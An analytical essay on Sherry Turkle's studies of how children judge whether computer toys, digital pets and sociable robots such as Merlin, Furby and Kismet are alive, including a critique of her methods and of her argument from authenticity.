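# Sherry Turkle's studies of children, digital pets and robots that are "alive enough"

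## Before digital pets: how children judged computer toys, 1978 to 1995

Sherry Turkle is a sociologist and clinical psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with a joint Harvard doctorate in sociology and personality psychology. For nearly fifty years she has studied how people think about computers, especially whether children consider machines alive when they talk, play or seem to need care. Her faculty profile, MIT's *Sherry Turkle*, lists books on subjects from French psychoanalysis to chatbots, which she covers in *Artificial Intimacy* (September 2026). Many of the children she met put computers in an in-between category, "sort of alive", and she later described such machines as "alive enough" for a relationship. The idea grew out of work she did between about 1978 and the mid-1990s, before digital pets existed.

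### Piaget on what children count as alive

Turkle took her question from Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who in the 1920s asked children whether things like clouds, dogs and rocks were alive. Young children often said that clouds were. Psychologists call this animism, the habit of treating lifeless things as alive or as having feelings and intentions.

Piaget (1929), in *The Child's Conception of the World*, distrusted fixed questionnaires. He argued that asking what makes the sun move suggests an outside agent to a child who may have thought the sun moved itself. He preferred an interview like a psychiatrist's, in which the questioner lets the child talk, keeps a hypothesis in mind and tests it with counter-suggestions. He also checked his topics against children's unprompted questions. One child of six and a half, told that dead leaves are certainly dead, objected that they move with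 the wind.

Piaget concluded that children's idea of life develops in four stages. At first, a child considers anything active or useful to be alive. Then life comes to mean movement, so at about six the child thinks a rolling stone, a river and a bicycle are all alive. By about eight, the child counts only things that move on their own. The stone and the bicycle no longer qualify because the child can see what pushes them, but the river still does as long as its flow has no visible cause. The child restricts life to animals and plants only at eleven or twelve, after the notion of movement from within has developed into one of growth, breathing and metabolism. (The ages follow Turkle's summary.) A child may therefore think a tree is alive because its branches wave, later decide it isn't because it stays in one place, and then consider it alive again because it grows.

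Piaget found that children's ideas about consciousness developed alongside their ideas about life. A child of nearly nine told him that the moon knows its own name because it is alive and moves. According to *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction* (2018), Piaget thought that children's animism was too implicit to ask about until they were four or five.

### Merlin on the beach

The electronic toys of the late 1970s didn't fit this account well, because most of them did impressive things without moving. Merlin, shaped like a telephone receiver, played tic-tac-toe. Simon lit up colored panels in a pattern for the player to repeat, and Speak and Spell called out words to spell. Only Big Trak, a programmable toy tank, moved around.

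In *The Second Self*, Turkle (1984) describes taking a carton of these toys and a tape recorder to a children's play group at the beach. Merlin's program played perfect tic-tac-toe most of the time but sometimes made a mistake, so a trick that beat it once usually failed on the next attempt. Robert, seven, copied the winning trick from his friend Craig and got only a draw. He called Merlin a cheating machine, said that if you cheat you're alive, and threw it into the sand. Craig, six, and Greg, eight, retrieved the toy and corrected him. Craig said it was not alive and wouldn't know if it broke. Greg granted that Merlin was smart enough to make the right noises, but said it didn't know whether it had won or lost, or even that it was cheating when it cheated. Jenny, six, objected that "Knowing is part of cheating."

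The children reach different verdicts, but they all judge Merlin by its state of mind, and none of them mentions movement. Turkle explains this partly by the toy's hardware. A child can see how a bicycle works by looking at its pedals and gears, but a child who breaks open a computer toy finds a chip or two, some wire and the batteries, none of which shows how it works. Children find much more to say about what the toy knows, wants or remembers.

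### The study of 88 children

The beach scene comes from Turkle's fieldwork, in which she observed, played with and interviewed more than 200 children over six years. Such fieldwork can show that children talk about machines in a certain way, but it is a poor way to estimate how many do. So she also ran a more structured study of 88 children aged 4 to 14, which she reports in an appendix to the book. She found them in day-care centers, play groups and schools, and describes them as a racially and ethnically mixed middle-class group, possibly more sophisticated than most because they lived in a city. Sixty-three were new to computers and computer toys. The other 25 had a computer toy at home or had worked with a computer at school for at least a term.

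Each activity was meant to start a conversation. The children drew something alive and something not alive, and talked about the drawings. They sorted 15 pictures into the same two groups and explained their choices. The pictures showed the sun, a cloud, a tree, a dog, a snake, an insect, an alarm clock, a car, an airplane, a bicycle, a telephone, a television, a typewriter, Superman and a Muppet. The children also played with ordinary toys and with the four computer toys, alone and with friends, while Turkle watched and asked whether the toys were alive.

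She then sorted their reasons into seven kinds: movement from place to place, other physical action ("the kettle boils"), whether the thing is real, moral reasons, biology, psychology, and everything else. Movement was the most common reason for ordinary objects. Of the 88 children, 53 used it for those objects and only 13 used it for computer objects. Her main comparison is between movement and other physical action, taken together, and psychological reasons, which appeal to intention, will, emotion or intellect.

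| Children giving at least one such reason | Ordinary objects: physical | Ordinary objects: psychological | Computer objects: physical | Computer objects: psychological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 88 | 68% | 11% | 17% | 67% |
| Aged 8 or under | 85% | 15% | 16% | 62% |
| Over 8 | 30% | 4% | 19% | 78% |
| 63 newcomers | not given | 11% | not given | 57% |
| 25 experienced | not given | 12% | not given | 92% |

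The rows need not add up to 100 because children who gave both kinds of reason are counted twice and those who gave neither are not counted.

The same children reasoned very differently about ordinary objects and computer objects. The older children had mostly given up physical reasons for biological ones when judging ordinary objects, much as Piaget would expect, but they still talked about computers in psychological terms at the age when the animism Piaget described fades.

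The evidence that such talk increases with age is weaker. The percentages imply about 61 younger children and 27 older ones, and in groups that small a rise from 62 to 78 percent could easily be chance (a two-proportion test gives p of about 0.15). The effect of experience is much firmer, with a p-value below 0.01. It is also more interesting, because one would expect children to psychologize a gadget only until they get used to it. But Turkle does not break the figures down by age and experience together, so if the experienced children were also older, age may account for part of the gap.

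Of the 88 children, 25 brought up cheating without being prompted. Among these 25, 67 percent of the four- to six-year-olds gave a bodily reason, such as that Merlin can't cheat because it has no hands. Half of the seven- and eight-year-olds pointed to behavior (it goes twice, it presses really fast), and 80 percent of those nine and older gave a psychological reason, usually that a cheat has to know it is cheating. Each percentage is based on only a handful of children, and Jenny gave a psychological reason at six, so the ages are only a rough guide.

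### Rational machines, emotional people

When asked whether computers were alive, many children wouldn't say yes or no. Anne, a nine-year-old who had already done a fair amount of programming, said a computer is "sort of alive" because it has to know how to make up a picture, whereas a television only passes one on. In a classroom where children could use the computer as much as they wanted, "sort of" was the most common answer. They said that the computer thinks but doesn't feel, or that it learns but can't decide what to learn.

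Others separated consciousness from life, which Piaget's children had not done. Tucker, six, failed to solve a number puzzle on Merlin, tied a few games of tic-tac-toe with it, and angrily accused it of cheating. He said it could cheat when a player left the room. He credited the toy with motives, even malicious ones, but when Turkle asked if it was alive he said no, explaining, "It's the batteries."

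Children's behavior did not always match their judgments either. Because of a programming fault, the first version of Speak and Spell could not be switched off partway through a ten-word sequence. A boy named Paul found he could stop it by pulling out the batteries, and a crowd of children then took turns doing this, shrieking about killing it and bringing it back. At a school where every child had almost unlimited computer time, fourth graders worked out an etiquette for shutting the machines down, and one thought it unfair to interrupt a program in the middle of its thinking. Turkle says these pupils knew that the computers were not alive in the way people are.

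Turkle argues that children used to decide what was special about people by comparing them with their "nearest neighbors", the family dog, cat or horse, and that speech and reason stood out in this comparison. Turkle (1996), in *They Are Our Future*, describes the computer as the new nearest neighbor. Because it already seemed able to reason, children came to see feelings as what made people special. David, a twelve-year-old programmer, expected clever computers to take over many jobs while people would still taste the food, love each other and go to church.

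The 1984 figures support this fairly well. Of the 88 children, 32 said how they thought computers differ from people. Feelings were mentioned by 20 percent of those aged eight or under and 88 percent of the older ones. Most of the other younger children talked about materials or origins, such as having wires rather than bones, or being made in a factory rather than by God. The groups are small (the percentages fit 3 of 15 and 15 of 17), but the gap is too wide to attribute to chance.

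Turkle was reassured that children who spent time with computers did not start to see people as machines. But she believed that thought and feeling are inseparable, and that a child who attributes thinking to computers and reserves feeling for people may end up with a shallow, sentimental notion of what feelings are.

### The dispute over the word "alive"

This research relies on children's answers when an adult asks whether something is alive, and psychologists had argued for decades about how much such answers reveal. Holland and Rohrman (1979), in *Distribution of the feature [+animate] in the lexicon of the child*, took the most skeptical position. By Turkle's account, they held that animism is a confusion about language, brought out by novel objects, rather than a real phenomenon. A child may call a cloud alive without believing that it eats, breathes or dies. And children who say a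 cloud is alive never mention clouds when asked to name living things.

Others objected to Piaget's examples. *What preschoolers know about animate and inanimate objects* presents evidence that children as young as three know a good deal about the difference. It criticizes Piaget for asking about the sun, the moon, rivers and wind, which children don't know well and which move with no apparent cause. The meaning of the word "alive" may also vary between communities. Anggoro, Waxman and Medin, in *The effects of naming practices on children's understanding of living things*, propose that basic ideas about living things are rooted in how a child's community names them.

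Turkle mostly avoids the objection. She says she is not concerned with whether children really believe a given object is alive, because the discussion the question provokes is interesting in itself. She concedes that Anne would not count as animistic by many researchers' criteria, since Anne does not think computers eat, sleep or breathe. But the question gets Anne reasoning about minds, which is what interests Turkle.

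That seems a good reply as far as it goes. If the word "alive" confuses children, it should confuse them about both clouds and computers, yet the same children gave quite different kinds of reasons for the two. The 92 percent figure among experienced children is also hard to reconcile with the charge that novelty explains everything. But the reply means that a study of how children talk cannot serve as evidence of what they believe. Turkle also saw that, although a child's own familiarity with computers seemed to enrich such talk, a whole culture's familiarity might end it by supplying a stock answer, "it's just a machine". Her data could not address that possibility.

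### Simulation games and many answers at once

By the 1990s children had learned the standard answer and told Turkle that computers were not alive, because living things breathe, have blood and are born. They still treated the machines as intelligent and even conscious. The software running on computers then raised the question of life again. In her 1998 essay *Cyborg Babies and Cy-Dough-Plasm*, Turkle reports on children who played with small robots, with SimLife, a game in which players mutate plants and animals into new species, and with Tierra, the biologist Thomas Ray's program in which self-copying bits of code compete for processor time and evolve.

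The children disagreed about whether computer creatures were alive. One answer was that the Tierra creatures were not alive because they were only in the computer, and another was that they were alive until you turned it off. One argument for the SimLife creatures being alive was that they could have babies, but an eleven-year-old disagreed because the babies' parents were just numbers. Robbie, ten, thought hers were "a little alive" and that with the modem on they might get out to America Online. Children were again using movement, Piaget's old criterion, but it now meant travel over a network and was mixed up with evolution and a wish to escape. Within a few seconds, one fifth grader described her Lego robot as something that wants to tell, something we want to tell us, and something we tell to tell us.

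Turkle calls this "cycling through" and sees it as a break with the early 1980s, when psychological reasoning had given children's answers some order. The evidence for a break is weaker than the evidence for the earlier finding, because the essay collects remarks without giving counts, and some of the 88 children had already combined physical and psychological reasons.

The same essay also makes her later history of the subject less clear. In a note added to *The Second Self* in 2004, Turkle writes that with robotic toys the talk has moved "from cognition to affect", from what the objects can do to how children and machines might feel about each other. Yet in 1998 she had summed up the first generation of computer toys by writing that "motion gave way to emotion", and the reissued book has nearly the same phrase. Children certainly talked about feelings early on. A five-year-old was sure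 that the *Star Wars* robots were alive because R2-D2 loves C-3PO, and a seven-year-old said Merlin was happy because it had made a happy sound. The 1984 percentages count both feeling and thinking as psychological, so they can't be used to work out how much of the early talk was about each.

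## The studies of digital pets and sociable robots, 1997 to 2003

The toys and robots Turkle studied from 1997 onward prompted children to look after them, unlike Merlin, which could make a child angry but made no requests. She called them relational artifacts, which Turkle, Breazeal and colleagues define in *Encounters with Kismet and Cog* as objects that present themselves as having "states of mind" that depend on how people treat them. They range from a plastic egg with a tiny screen to research robots at MIT. A child has to work out what each one seems to need and then provide it. Turkle calls this care nurturance, and she came to think it was the main reason children grew attached to these objects.

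### Toys that ask for care

The Tamagotchi, a virtual creature from the Japanese company Bandai, became a fad in the United States in 1997. It had four hearts for hunger and four for happiness, all empty at the start, and the child filled them by feeding the creature or playing with it. The child also had to clean it and nurse it when it was sick. A neglected Tamagotchi grew into an unattractive alien. In the Japanese version it could die, and some owners could then send it to a virtual graveyard. In the gentler American version, the creature became an angel and went back to its home planet, and the child could press a reset button to start again. Many parents looked after the Tamagotchis during school hours, so the toys beeped during business meetings.

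Caring for Furby, the furry talking toy of 1998 and 1999, mostly meant teaching it. A new Furby spoke only "Furbish" and was programmed to use more and more simple English phrases over time, whatever language a child spoke to it. Most children between five and nine still believed that they were teaching it English. Caleb Chung, one of its inventors, explained on the radio program *Radiolab* that he had followed three rules for making a toy seem alive: it should show emotions, be aware of itself and its surroundings, and change its behavior over time. The scripted English followed the third rule and gave children apparent proof that their lessons were working.

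AIBO, Sony's robot dog, cost about $2,500. It responded to sound and touch, made musical noises to signal its needs and moods, and developed a different "personality" depending on how its owner treated it. Later models could recognize the face and voice of a "primary caregiver".

My Real Baby, a $100 doll from Hasbro and the robotics company iRobot, went on sale in late 2000. At first it stared and cooed, then it asked for things such as its bottle, and eventually it formed fuller sentences. Its reactions depended on its mood, so bouncing made a happy doll happier and a grumpy one grumpier. An earlier iRobot prototype called Bit stayed upset until someone soothed it or it cried itself to sleep. The makers softened this behavior in the doll they sold. According to Hafner's *New York Times* article *As Robot Pets and Dolls Multiply, Children React in New Ways*, an ignored My Real Baby fussed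 for a while and then fell asleep.

Turkle (2007), in *Authenticity in the age of digital companions*, calls nurturance the "killer app" of relations between people and computers. She argues that when a toy asks for care and then seems to thrive, the child feels like a successful parent, becomes attached, and starts to imagine that the toy cares in return. The toys were built to encourage this. But her studies had no comparison group, such as children who took home a Furby that didn't ask for care, so they can't separate the effect of caring for a toy from the effect of owning a new, talkative one.

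### Furbies at home

Turkle and her research assistant Jennifer Audley watched children aged 5 to 10 play with Furbies at after-school centers around Boston. They also sent Furbies home with children, about 30 of them by Turkle's count, and asked the children and their parents to keep diaries. The researchers repeatedly asked whether the Furby was alive, whether it was like a real pet, and whether it knew the child. Audley told Hafner that children often decided it was alive "in a Furby kind of way", rather than in a human or animal way.

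In *Whither Psychoanalysis in Computer Culture?*, Turkle (2004) quotes some of the answers. Katherine, five, said that she loved her Furby and that it was more alive than a Tamagotchi because it liked to sleep with her. Jen, nine, really liked taking care of her Furby, so she guessed it was alive, or at least "as alive as you can be if you don't eat". She thought it was more alive than an owl because it knew more and you could talk to it, but that it couldn't be an animal because it needed batteries. Laurie, eight, thought that Furbies die when someone removes their batteries, and that people have a big battery inside too.

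Turkle concludes that the children answered in terms of how they felt about the Furby and how it might feel about them, not what it could do. This describes Katherine's answer well. Jen mentions care first but then brings in knowledge, speech, eating and batteries, and Laurie's answer is mostly about power supplies.

Turkle also reports one of the remarks inconsistently. In the 2004 article, six-year-old Ron says that his Furby is "alive for a Furby" and that something this smart should have arms, because it might want to pick something up or hug him. In the Kismet and Cog paper, a six-year-old named Charlie says nearly the same thing. The researchers disguised names, which would explain the different name. But the same paper also quotes an unnamed child who says "My Furby is alive because it loves me", and then says that the Furby wants to sleep with the child, needs arms and wants a hug.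 This looks like Katherine's and Ron's answers combined, with a new first sentence that states Turkle's conclusion. Perhaps a third child said all of it. If not, the change matters much more than a change of name, because the study is about the reasons children give.

The accounts also conflict on whether children still saw a broken Furby as a creature. Turkle writes that when the toys began to break, most children refused a replacement and wanted their own Furby "cured", as parents would with a sick baby. Audley, who took midnight calls from frantic parents and rushed over with new Furbies, agrees that the children had no interest in the replacements. But she told Hafner that they seemed to feel betrayed and embarrassed because the toy "had revealed its nature as a machine", and that they were unwilling to invest that kind of feeling in an object again. Different children may have reacted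 differently, but without counts there is no way to tell which reaction was more common.

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, raised a more general doubt in the same article. She said that children treat practically everything as alive when they are pretending, and that this doesn't mean they are confused about what is alive. The diaries and the "Furby kind of alive" answers partly answer this doubt, because the children were responding to a direct question and drawing distinctions. Tucking a Furby into bed is much weaker evidence, because children do that with teddy bears.

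### AIBO and My Real Baby at school and at home

Between 2001 and 2003 Turkle's team took the robots AIBO and My Real Baby on weekly visits to schools and nursing homes. Turkle (2012) says in *Nadejście kultury robotycznej*, the Polish version of her essay *A Nascent Robotics Culture*, that several hundred people took part, counting children and elderly people together. The children met the robots in group sessions at school. Some then took one home for a few weeks, and the researchers visited them there.

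Melanie, ten, had two busy professional parents and spent much of her time with babysitters. She missed her father and talked about him constantly. She thought that AIBO and My Real Baby must have felt confused at her school, where so many people looked after them that they couldn't know who their mother and father were. When a third-grade boy poked My Real Baby's eyes and pinched its rubber skin, she took the doll from him, held it and whispered to it. At home she put both robots to bed on a silk pillow beside her own bed. When AIBO began to wheeze and stagger, she and a friend nursed it like a sick animal.

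Melanie knew that My Real Baby was a machine, and said it might die if its batteries ran out or if it broke beyond repair. But she also said that she was aware of pretending with other dolls, whereas she felt like My Real Baby's real mother. This is probably the best piece of evidence in the fieldwork for Turkle's view that these toys differ from ordinary dolls, because Melanie made the comparison without being asked.

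Turkle explains Melanie's devotion by her wish for more attention from her parents. She describes a similar background for Orelia, also ten, who responded in the opposite way. During several visits, Orelia's mother did not touch her, speak to her directly or look her in the eye. Orelia kept an AIBO at home and wrote a diary about it, but insisted that its love was fake because someone had programmed it, and that she could not love something unable to love her back. Turkle says that children use robots to express different ways of coping with their parents. This may be true, but it is very hard to test because it fits both a girl who mothers the robots and a girl who rejects one.

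### Sixty children meet Kismet and Cog

In the summer of 2001 Turkle worked with two MIT roboticists, Cynthia Breazeal and Brian Scassellati, to introduce 60 children to their robots, Kismet and Cog. Breazeal's Kismet was a head with paper ears, red rubber lips and large doll eyes with false lashes. It could appear to make eye contact, change its expression, babble, and sometimes repeat a word. Breazeal had designed it to look like an infant so that people would want to take care of it. Scassellati's Cog was the upper half of a humanoid body. It turned toward people and copied their arm movements, but it couldn't speak or understand speech.

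The team posted invitations at summer programs and community organizations, and interested families got in touch. On arrival each child was paired with a clinical researcher for the day, and the visit then went as follows:

1. The children heard a short description of the day and met the robot as a group.
2. Each child had about 20 minutes with the robot and could do anything that would not hurt either of them. Stuffed toys lay nearby. The researchers tried not to interfere, but they prompted children who seemed anxious or asked for guidance.
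3. The clinical researcher interviewed the child. The standard questions included whether the robot was alive, whether it could be a friend, and whether the child would like to have it at home, with reasons for each answer.
4. The children returned as a group for about 30 minutes with the robot and its roboticist.

Most children met only one of the two robots, Kismet or Cog. Kismet had trouble at various times with hearing, speaking and tracking eyes, and one of Cog's arms did not work for the whole study. These faults were useful because the researchers could see what children did when a robot ignored them.

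The children mostly kept trying. Heather, seven, spent her session trying to get Cog to raise its arm so that she could balance a toy on it. The arm dropped every time she succeeded, and she went through the whole collection of toys. Marianne, ten, asked Kismet the same question more and more gently, apologized for not catching its reply, and sang it the alphabet. Adam, six, told Kismet to shut up and pushed a metal object into its mouth, but he stayed too.

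The children also made excuses for the robots. They said Kismet was deaf, ill, shy, asleep, too young to understand, or speaking a foreign language. Chi, who was six and knew no Korean, was sure it was speaking Korean. Others took the failures personally. Children were hurt when Kismet said somebody else's name, and when it said their own, even the oldest and most skeptical called this proof that it liked them. Jonathan, eight, whose older brothers often beat him up, decided at the end of his session that Kismet had gone quiet because it liked his brothers better.

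Turkle and colleagues infer that once children have accepted a robot as social, they will treat it as a disabled creature, not a broken machine, when it fails. They add that children do not respond this way to a broken Furby, AIBO or My Real Baby. This exception agrees with Audley's account of betrayed Furby owners, but not with Turkle's later account of children who wanted their sick Furbies cured, or with Melanie's nursing of AIBO.

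The paper describes the work as exploratory rather than experimental. There was no comparison group, and families who answer an invitation to a study about robots probably have children who like robots. According to SuperSummary's guide to Turkle's book *Alone Together* (2011), Turkle reports that many of the children who met Cog had parents who neglected them. Such children might well be more eager than most for a robot's attention.

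The adults may have influenced the children too. At least one clinical researcher and one roboticist staffed every session, and they prompted the children, for example by asking a child to get Cog to wave. When Jazmyn, nine, said that a new version of Cog should be able to dance, Scassellati asked whether it should dance for her or with her, and then whether she wanted to dance with it. Piaget had warned against questions that put ideas in a child's head, and these come close to doing that. But Jazmyn later told another researcher that she would teach Cog to hug her if its other arm worked, and no one seems to have suggested that to her.

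The paper lists the children's ages as 8 to 13, but six of the 18 named participants whose ages it gives are between 5 and 7. Turkle's 2007 article gives the range as 5 to 13, which is presumably right. The difference matters because young children often call things alive anyway, so a five-year-old who thinks a robot has feelings is much less surprising than a twelve-year-old who does.

### Showing children how Cog works

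Scassellati felt it was wrong to let children leave the laboratory believing Cog was a living creature, so the team added what it called demystification for 30 of the children. After a child had played with Cog, Scassellati explained how it worked and demonstrated how it processed information. He showed the child the computers that ran it and the monitors that displayed what its cameras picked up, and answered questions. Then he turned off Cog's control program and let the child "drive" the robot from a computer.

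The researchers had expected the explanation to weaken the children's sense that Cog was sentient, but it had "very little visible effect". Turkle reports that within minutes the children were again treating Cog as a playmate and competing for its attention. The few who had seen the robot as a mechanism from the start became surer of that view. Turkle and colleagues compare the explanation to telling a child that a best friend's mind consists of electrical impulses and chemical reactions, which may be accurate but does not end the friendship.

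Their main example is nine-year-old Blair. In her first session she said Cog was happy and was trying to greet her. Afterwards she watched the monitor, correctly guessed that Cog would look at her bright shirt, and controlled its movements. She enjoyed this more than the first session. She still thought losing an arm had hurt Cog's feelings and still said it was alive. An interviewer pointed out that she had earlier called it alive because it moved on its own, but this time she had been moving it. Blair answered that it had felt "more alive", maybe because she got to move it, and that "it just felt more real."

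Turkle and colleagues take this to mean that Blair's sense of a relationship with Cog counted for more than any formal idea of life. But in that answer she says that moving the robot made it feel more real, and doesn't mention a relationship. She might have said the same about a very good puppet. The demonstration also gave children more time with Cog and an enjoyable new way to play with it, which could have offset any effect of the explanation. A better test would have explained the machinery to some children and let others drive the robot without an explanation. The paper gives no figures for how many of the 30 called Cog alive before and after. Still, if the lesson had changed many children's minds, the researchers would probably have noticed, since they expected it to.

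### Reasons of attachment and care

Turkle based her 2004 account of a shift "from cognition to affect" on these studies. She found that children around 2000 called relational artifacts "sort of alive" because they felt attached to the objects and believed the attachment was mutual. Before any of the 60 children met Kismet or Cog, she had already written, in her contribution to Edge's *What Is Today's Most Important Unreported Story?* (2000), that children were learning that some objects "require (and promise) emotional nurturance".

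Children's responses to machines seem to have changed. Robert threw Merlin into the sand because it cheated, while Jonathan was hurt because he thought Kismet preferred his brothers. Children hugged and kissed the robots, one made clay treats for Kismet, and another promised to protect it "against all evil".

But children still gave the older kinds of reasons. Imani, nine, said that Kismet was definitely alive because it talked and moved like a person. Jimmy, a seriously ill first grader, thought AIBO was alive in a way because it could get around by itself and its lights showed when it was angry or happy. Blair's first reason was also movement. Attachment seems to have joined thinking and movement among the children's reasons rather than replaced them.

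It is impossible to say how large the addition was, because these later publications contain no percentages like those Turkle gave for the 88 children. The conditions had also changed. Children had not taken Merlin home for weeks with a diary to fill in, and the question "Does it know you?" invites a child to talk about a relationship.

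## How "alive enough" became a concept and a warning, 1984 to 2011

Turkle's phrase "alive enough" concerns whether a child will accept a robot as a friend, which is a separate question from whether the child thinks the robot is alive. She first used the phrase for several very different things, then for relationships with machines, and later still as a warning.

### From butterflies to robots

In *The Second Self*, Turkle applies the phrase "alive enough" to a butterfly. She suggests that children who pull off its wings can bear to do so because it is "alive enough to fly" but far enough from human life that killing it seems almost acceptable. She then compares the computer to the butterfly, since both seem alive in some ways but not in many others. Ralph, four, told her that spiders are not alive "because you can kill them". His logic is backward, but he had noticed how people treat spiders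 and used that to decide whether spiders are alive.

In her 1998 essay, Turkle applied the phrase to creatures on a screen. StarLogo, a programming language by Mitchel Resnick of the MIT Media Laboratory, let children control hundreds of creatures at once. Its simulated termites followed two rules. A termite carrying nothing picked up any wood chip it bumped into, and a termite carrying a chip put it down when it bumped into another chip. Piles of chips formed although nobody had told the termites to build any, and children found this lifelike. When they ordered the creatures to gather, they found the result dull and a kind of cheating. Creatures had to do more than follow orders to seem "alive enough" to be interesting.

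Turkle and colleagues next used the phrase to explain why children kept trying to talk to the robots Kismet and Cog. The children assumed that the robots were "alive enough" that trying harder would get through to them. Some babbled Kismet's sounds back to it. Cog had only raised its arm, but five-year-old Mort decided that it was talking in sign language.

In an interview that Jenkins (2011) published as *Does This Technology Serve Human Purposes?*, Turkle said that earlier generations called computational objects "sort of alive", while the new generation calls them "alive enough" to do certain jobs. She described this as a new pragmatism, in which a robot could be alive enough for care and companionship and, in the extreme case, for affection.

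Most of the children who met Kismet and Cog still thought of the robots as "sort of alive", and Turkle does not quote a particular child saying "alive enough" in any of these passages. The phrase seems to be her name for an attitude she noticed, more than a new answer children gave.

### A standard that depends on the purpose

A machine can be alive enough for some purpose even if everyone involved would say it is not alive, just as a child can be tall enough for a roller coaster without being tall. The same robot may be alive enough to play with but not to confide in, and people can judge this without settling what life is.

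At Thanksgiving in 2005, Turkle took her fourteen-year-old daughter to an exhibition about Darwin at the American Museum of Natural History in New York. In *Diary*, Turkle (2006) describes two live Galapagos turtles at the entrance, one out of sight and the other completely still. Her daughter said the museum could have used a robot. Turkle then asked others in the queue whether they cared that the turtle was alive. A ten-year-old preferred a robot because the turtle's water looked dirty. A twelve-year-old girl said, "For what the turtles do, you didn't have to have the live ones," and her father protested that the whole point was that they were real. Several children thought a museum with a robot turtle would not need to tell visitors it was a robot.

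The twelve-year-old applied the same kind of standard, since the turtle's job was to sit in a cage and a robot could do that. Turkle found the children's answers unsettling and later overstated them, writing that the children struggled to find any purpose for living things. Her daughter also felt sorry for the captive turtle, and Slee (2012), in *Alone Together 1*, a blog post about Turkle's book, says that several other children shared this concern. Someone who prefers a robot so that the animal can stay at home cares a good deal about whether the animal is alive.

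The children who met the MIT robots set different standards for different degrees of friendship. Steven, thirteen, thought Cog was trying to say hello to him. He said a robot could be a friend but not a good friend, because it had no heart and would not feel much even if a girlfriend broke up with it. Philip, twelve, agreed that it could have "a broken eye, but not a heartbreak". A ten-year-old who had played with Kismet said she would love to have a robot at home, but it couldn't be a best friend because it might know everything and so might always be correcting her.

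"Alive enough" fits Steven and Philip well, but it fits the ten-year-old less well because that child's robot fails by being too good. Fara, eleven, even counted Cog's limits in its favor. She told Turkle and colleagues that a robot wouldn't try to hurt her feelings and was easier to forgive because "it doesn't really understand". Bridget, in *Alone Together*, asked for less than Philip did. In a passage that SuperSummary quotes, she imagines that a robot could be comforting if it performed pain, so pretended heartbreak might be enough for her.

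### Eye contact and teddy bears

Turkle argues that such simple machines are alive enough for so many people because human beings evolved without any need to tell real relationships from simulated ones. People therefore respond to eye contact, a gaze that follows them around the room or a friendly gesture as if someone were there. She calls these cues Darwinian buttons. Toy designers know how to use them. Chung told Radiolab (2011) that he made Furby's eyes move up and down because a baby looking at its mother scans her face from eyebrows to mouth, whereas sideways glances look shifty. The term "Darwinian buttons" suggests an inborn reflex, but Turkle's studies could not establish one, because even a five-year-old has had years of practice with faces.

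She also contrasts projection with engagement. The psychoanalyst D. W. Winnicott called teddy bears and rag dolls transitional objects. An infant at first experiences its mother as inseparable from itself. The bear feels almost like part of the child but is also the child's first "not-me" possession, and it helps the child move toward relationships with separate people. Because the bear does nothing, the child can decide what the bear thinks and feels. This is projection. On Radiolab, Turkle gives the example of a girl who feels guilty about breaking her mother's china and puts her Barbie dolls in detention.

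A digital doll that cries inconsolably or says "Hug me!" makes demands that the child has to respond to, which Turkle calls engagement. Children may lose something with such toys. A review of *Alone Together* in American Scientist notes that child psychiatrists value inanimate toys partly because children write the script themselves and use it to work through problems in their development.

Turkle illustrates the change with two girls. In the early 1980s Deborah, thirteen, spoke of putting a piece of her mind into the computer's mind. Twenty years later Fara said that Cog wasn't like a toy, because you can't teach a toy, and that it was "like something that's part of you", something you love, like a baby. Turkle thinks Fara was relating to Cog as a separate being. But "part of you" is close to Winnicott's description of the teddy bear.

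Children also supplied much of the robots' side of the relationship. Samantha, six, asked Kismet whether her clay birthday cake was good and answered "Yep!" on the robot's behalf. Turkle and colleagues use the heading "Robot as Rorschach", after the inkblots onto which people project their own thoughts, but later argue that the comparison has become far less useful. In 2007 Turkle wrote that people act out their relationships with robots, "projecting the robot's side as well as their own". Engagement seems to add to projection instead of replacing it, with the child imagining the feelings behind the robot's demands.

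### Estelle and the silent robot

Like Jonathan, twelve-year-old Estelle felt rejected by Kismet, which malfunctioned when she met it. According to a summary on MetaFilter's *But, but, is not Johnny 5 alive?* (2011), which quotes *Alone Together*, she became convinced that the robot had gone quiet because it didn't like her. She turned sullen and went to load up on the researchers' snacks. The team held an emergency meeting on whether it was ethical to expose a child to a sociable robot whose faults made it seem uninterested in her. "Can a broken robot break a child?" they asked. Turkle points out that nobody would worry like this about a torn rag doll or a damaged copy of Microsoft Word.

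Estelle's distress is good evidence that the robot's apparent opinion mattered to her, but a study built around a single day's visit could not have detected lasting harm.

Being open with children about how a robot worked was one possible safeguard, and Turkle and colleagues hoped it might also make their relationship with the machine more authentic. But the sessions meant to demystify Cog had changed so little that this safeguard looked weak.

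### The argument from authenticity

Turkle did not oppose these machines at first. In the 1970s she taught at MIT with Joseph Weizenbaum, whose program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. Weizenbaum was disturbed that students who knew how the program worked still wanted to be alone with it. Turkle wanted to reassure him, because she thought ELIZA was no more threatening than an interactive diary. Thirty years later she wondered whether she had underestimated users' connection to the program.

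Her public statements hardened gradually. She told Hafner that people were forming a new kind of relationship with virtual pets and that researchers needed to study it carefully. Bostick says in *Outsourcing Empathy?* that Turkle, in her 2017 preface to *Alone Together*, traces her misgivings to an encounter with Cog two decades earlier. Yet the Kismet and Cog paper ends with an open question, "What is a relationship?" By 2011 she was telling Jenkins that "nanny-bots" and robots for old people that pretend affection are seductive, and that her research showed that people were vulnerable to them.

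Her case, spread over several essays and the book, runs roughly as follows:

1. Machines that make eye contact or ask for care lead people to feel that the machines care about them.
2. People go on feeling this after they learn how the machine works.
3. The machine understands nothing and feels nothing.
4. A relationship is authentic only if both parties can understand and feel.
5. The relationship with the machine is therefore not authentic, and it rests on a deceitful exchange.
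6. People who get used to such companions will expect less of one another, and children may not learn empathy.
7. Robots should therefore not become companions for children or old people.

Turkle's fieldwork supports only the claims about how people respond to the machines. Children's comments about a robot cannot settle whether it feels anything, and the requirement that both parties feel something is a view about what counts as a relationship.

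The biggest jump is from calling the bond inauthentic to calling it bad for the child. A bond with a teddy bear isn't authentic in this sense either, and Turkle follows Winnicott in thinking it helps children develop. So the harm must come from something else, such as the robot's pretense of caring or the human company it displaces. Turkle asks whether these attachments might be good for people in the "feel good" sense but bad for them as moral beings, and says the answer depends on what kind of people they are becoming. That is partly a prediction about how children will grow up, and remarks made after twenty minutes with Kismet can't confirm it. If anything, Steven and Philip count against it, because both boys could say what a robot lacked, even though Steven took Cog's raised arm for a greeting.

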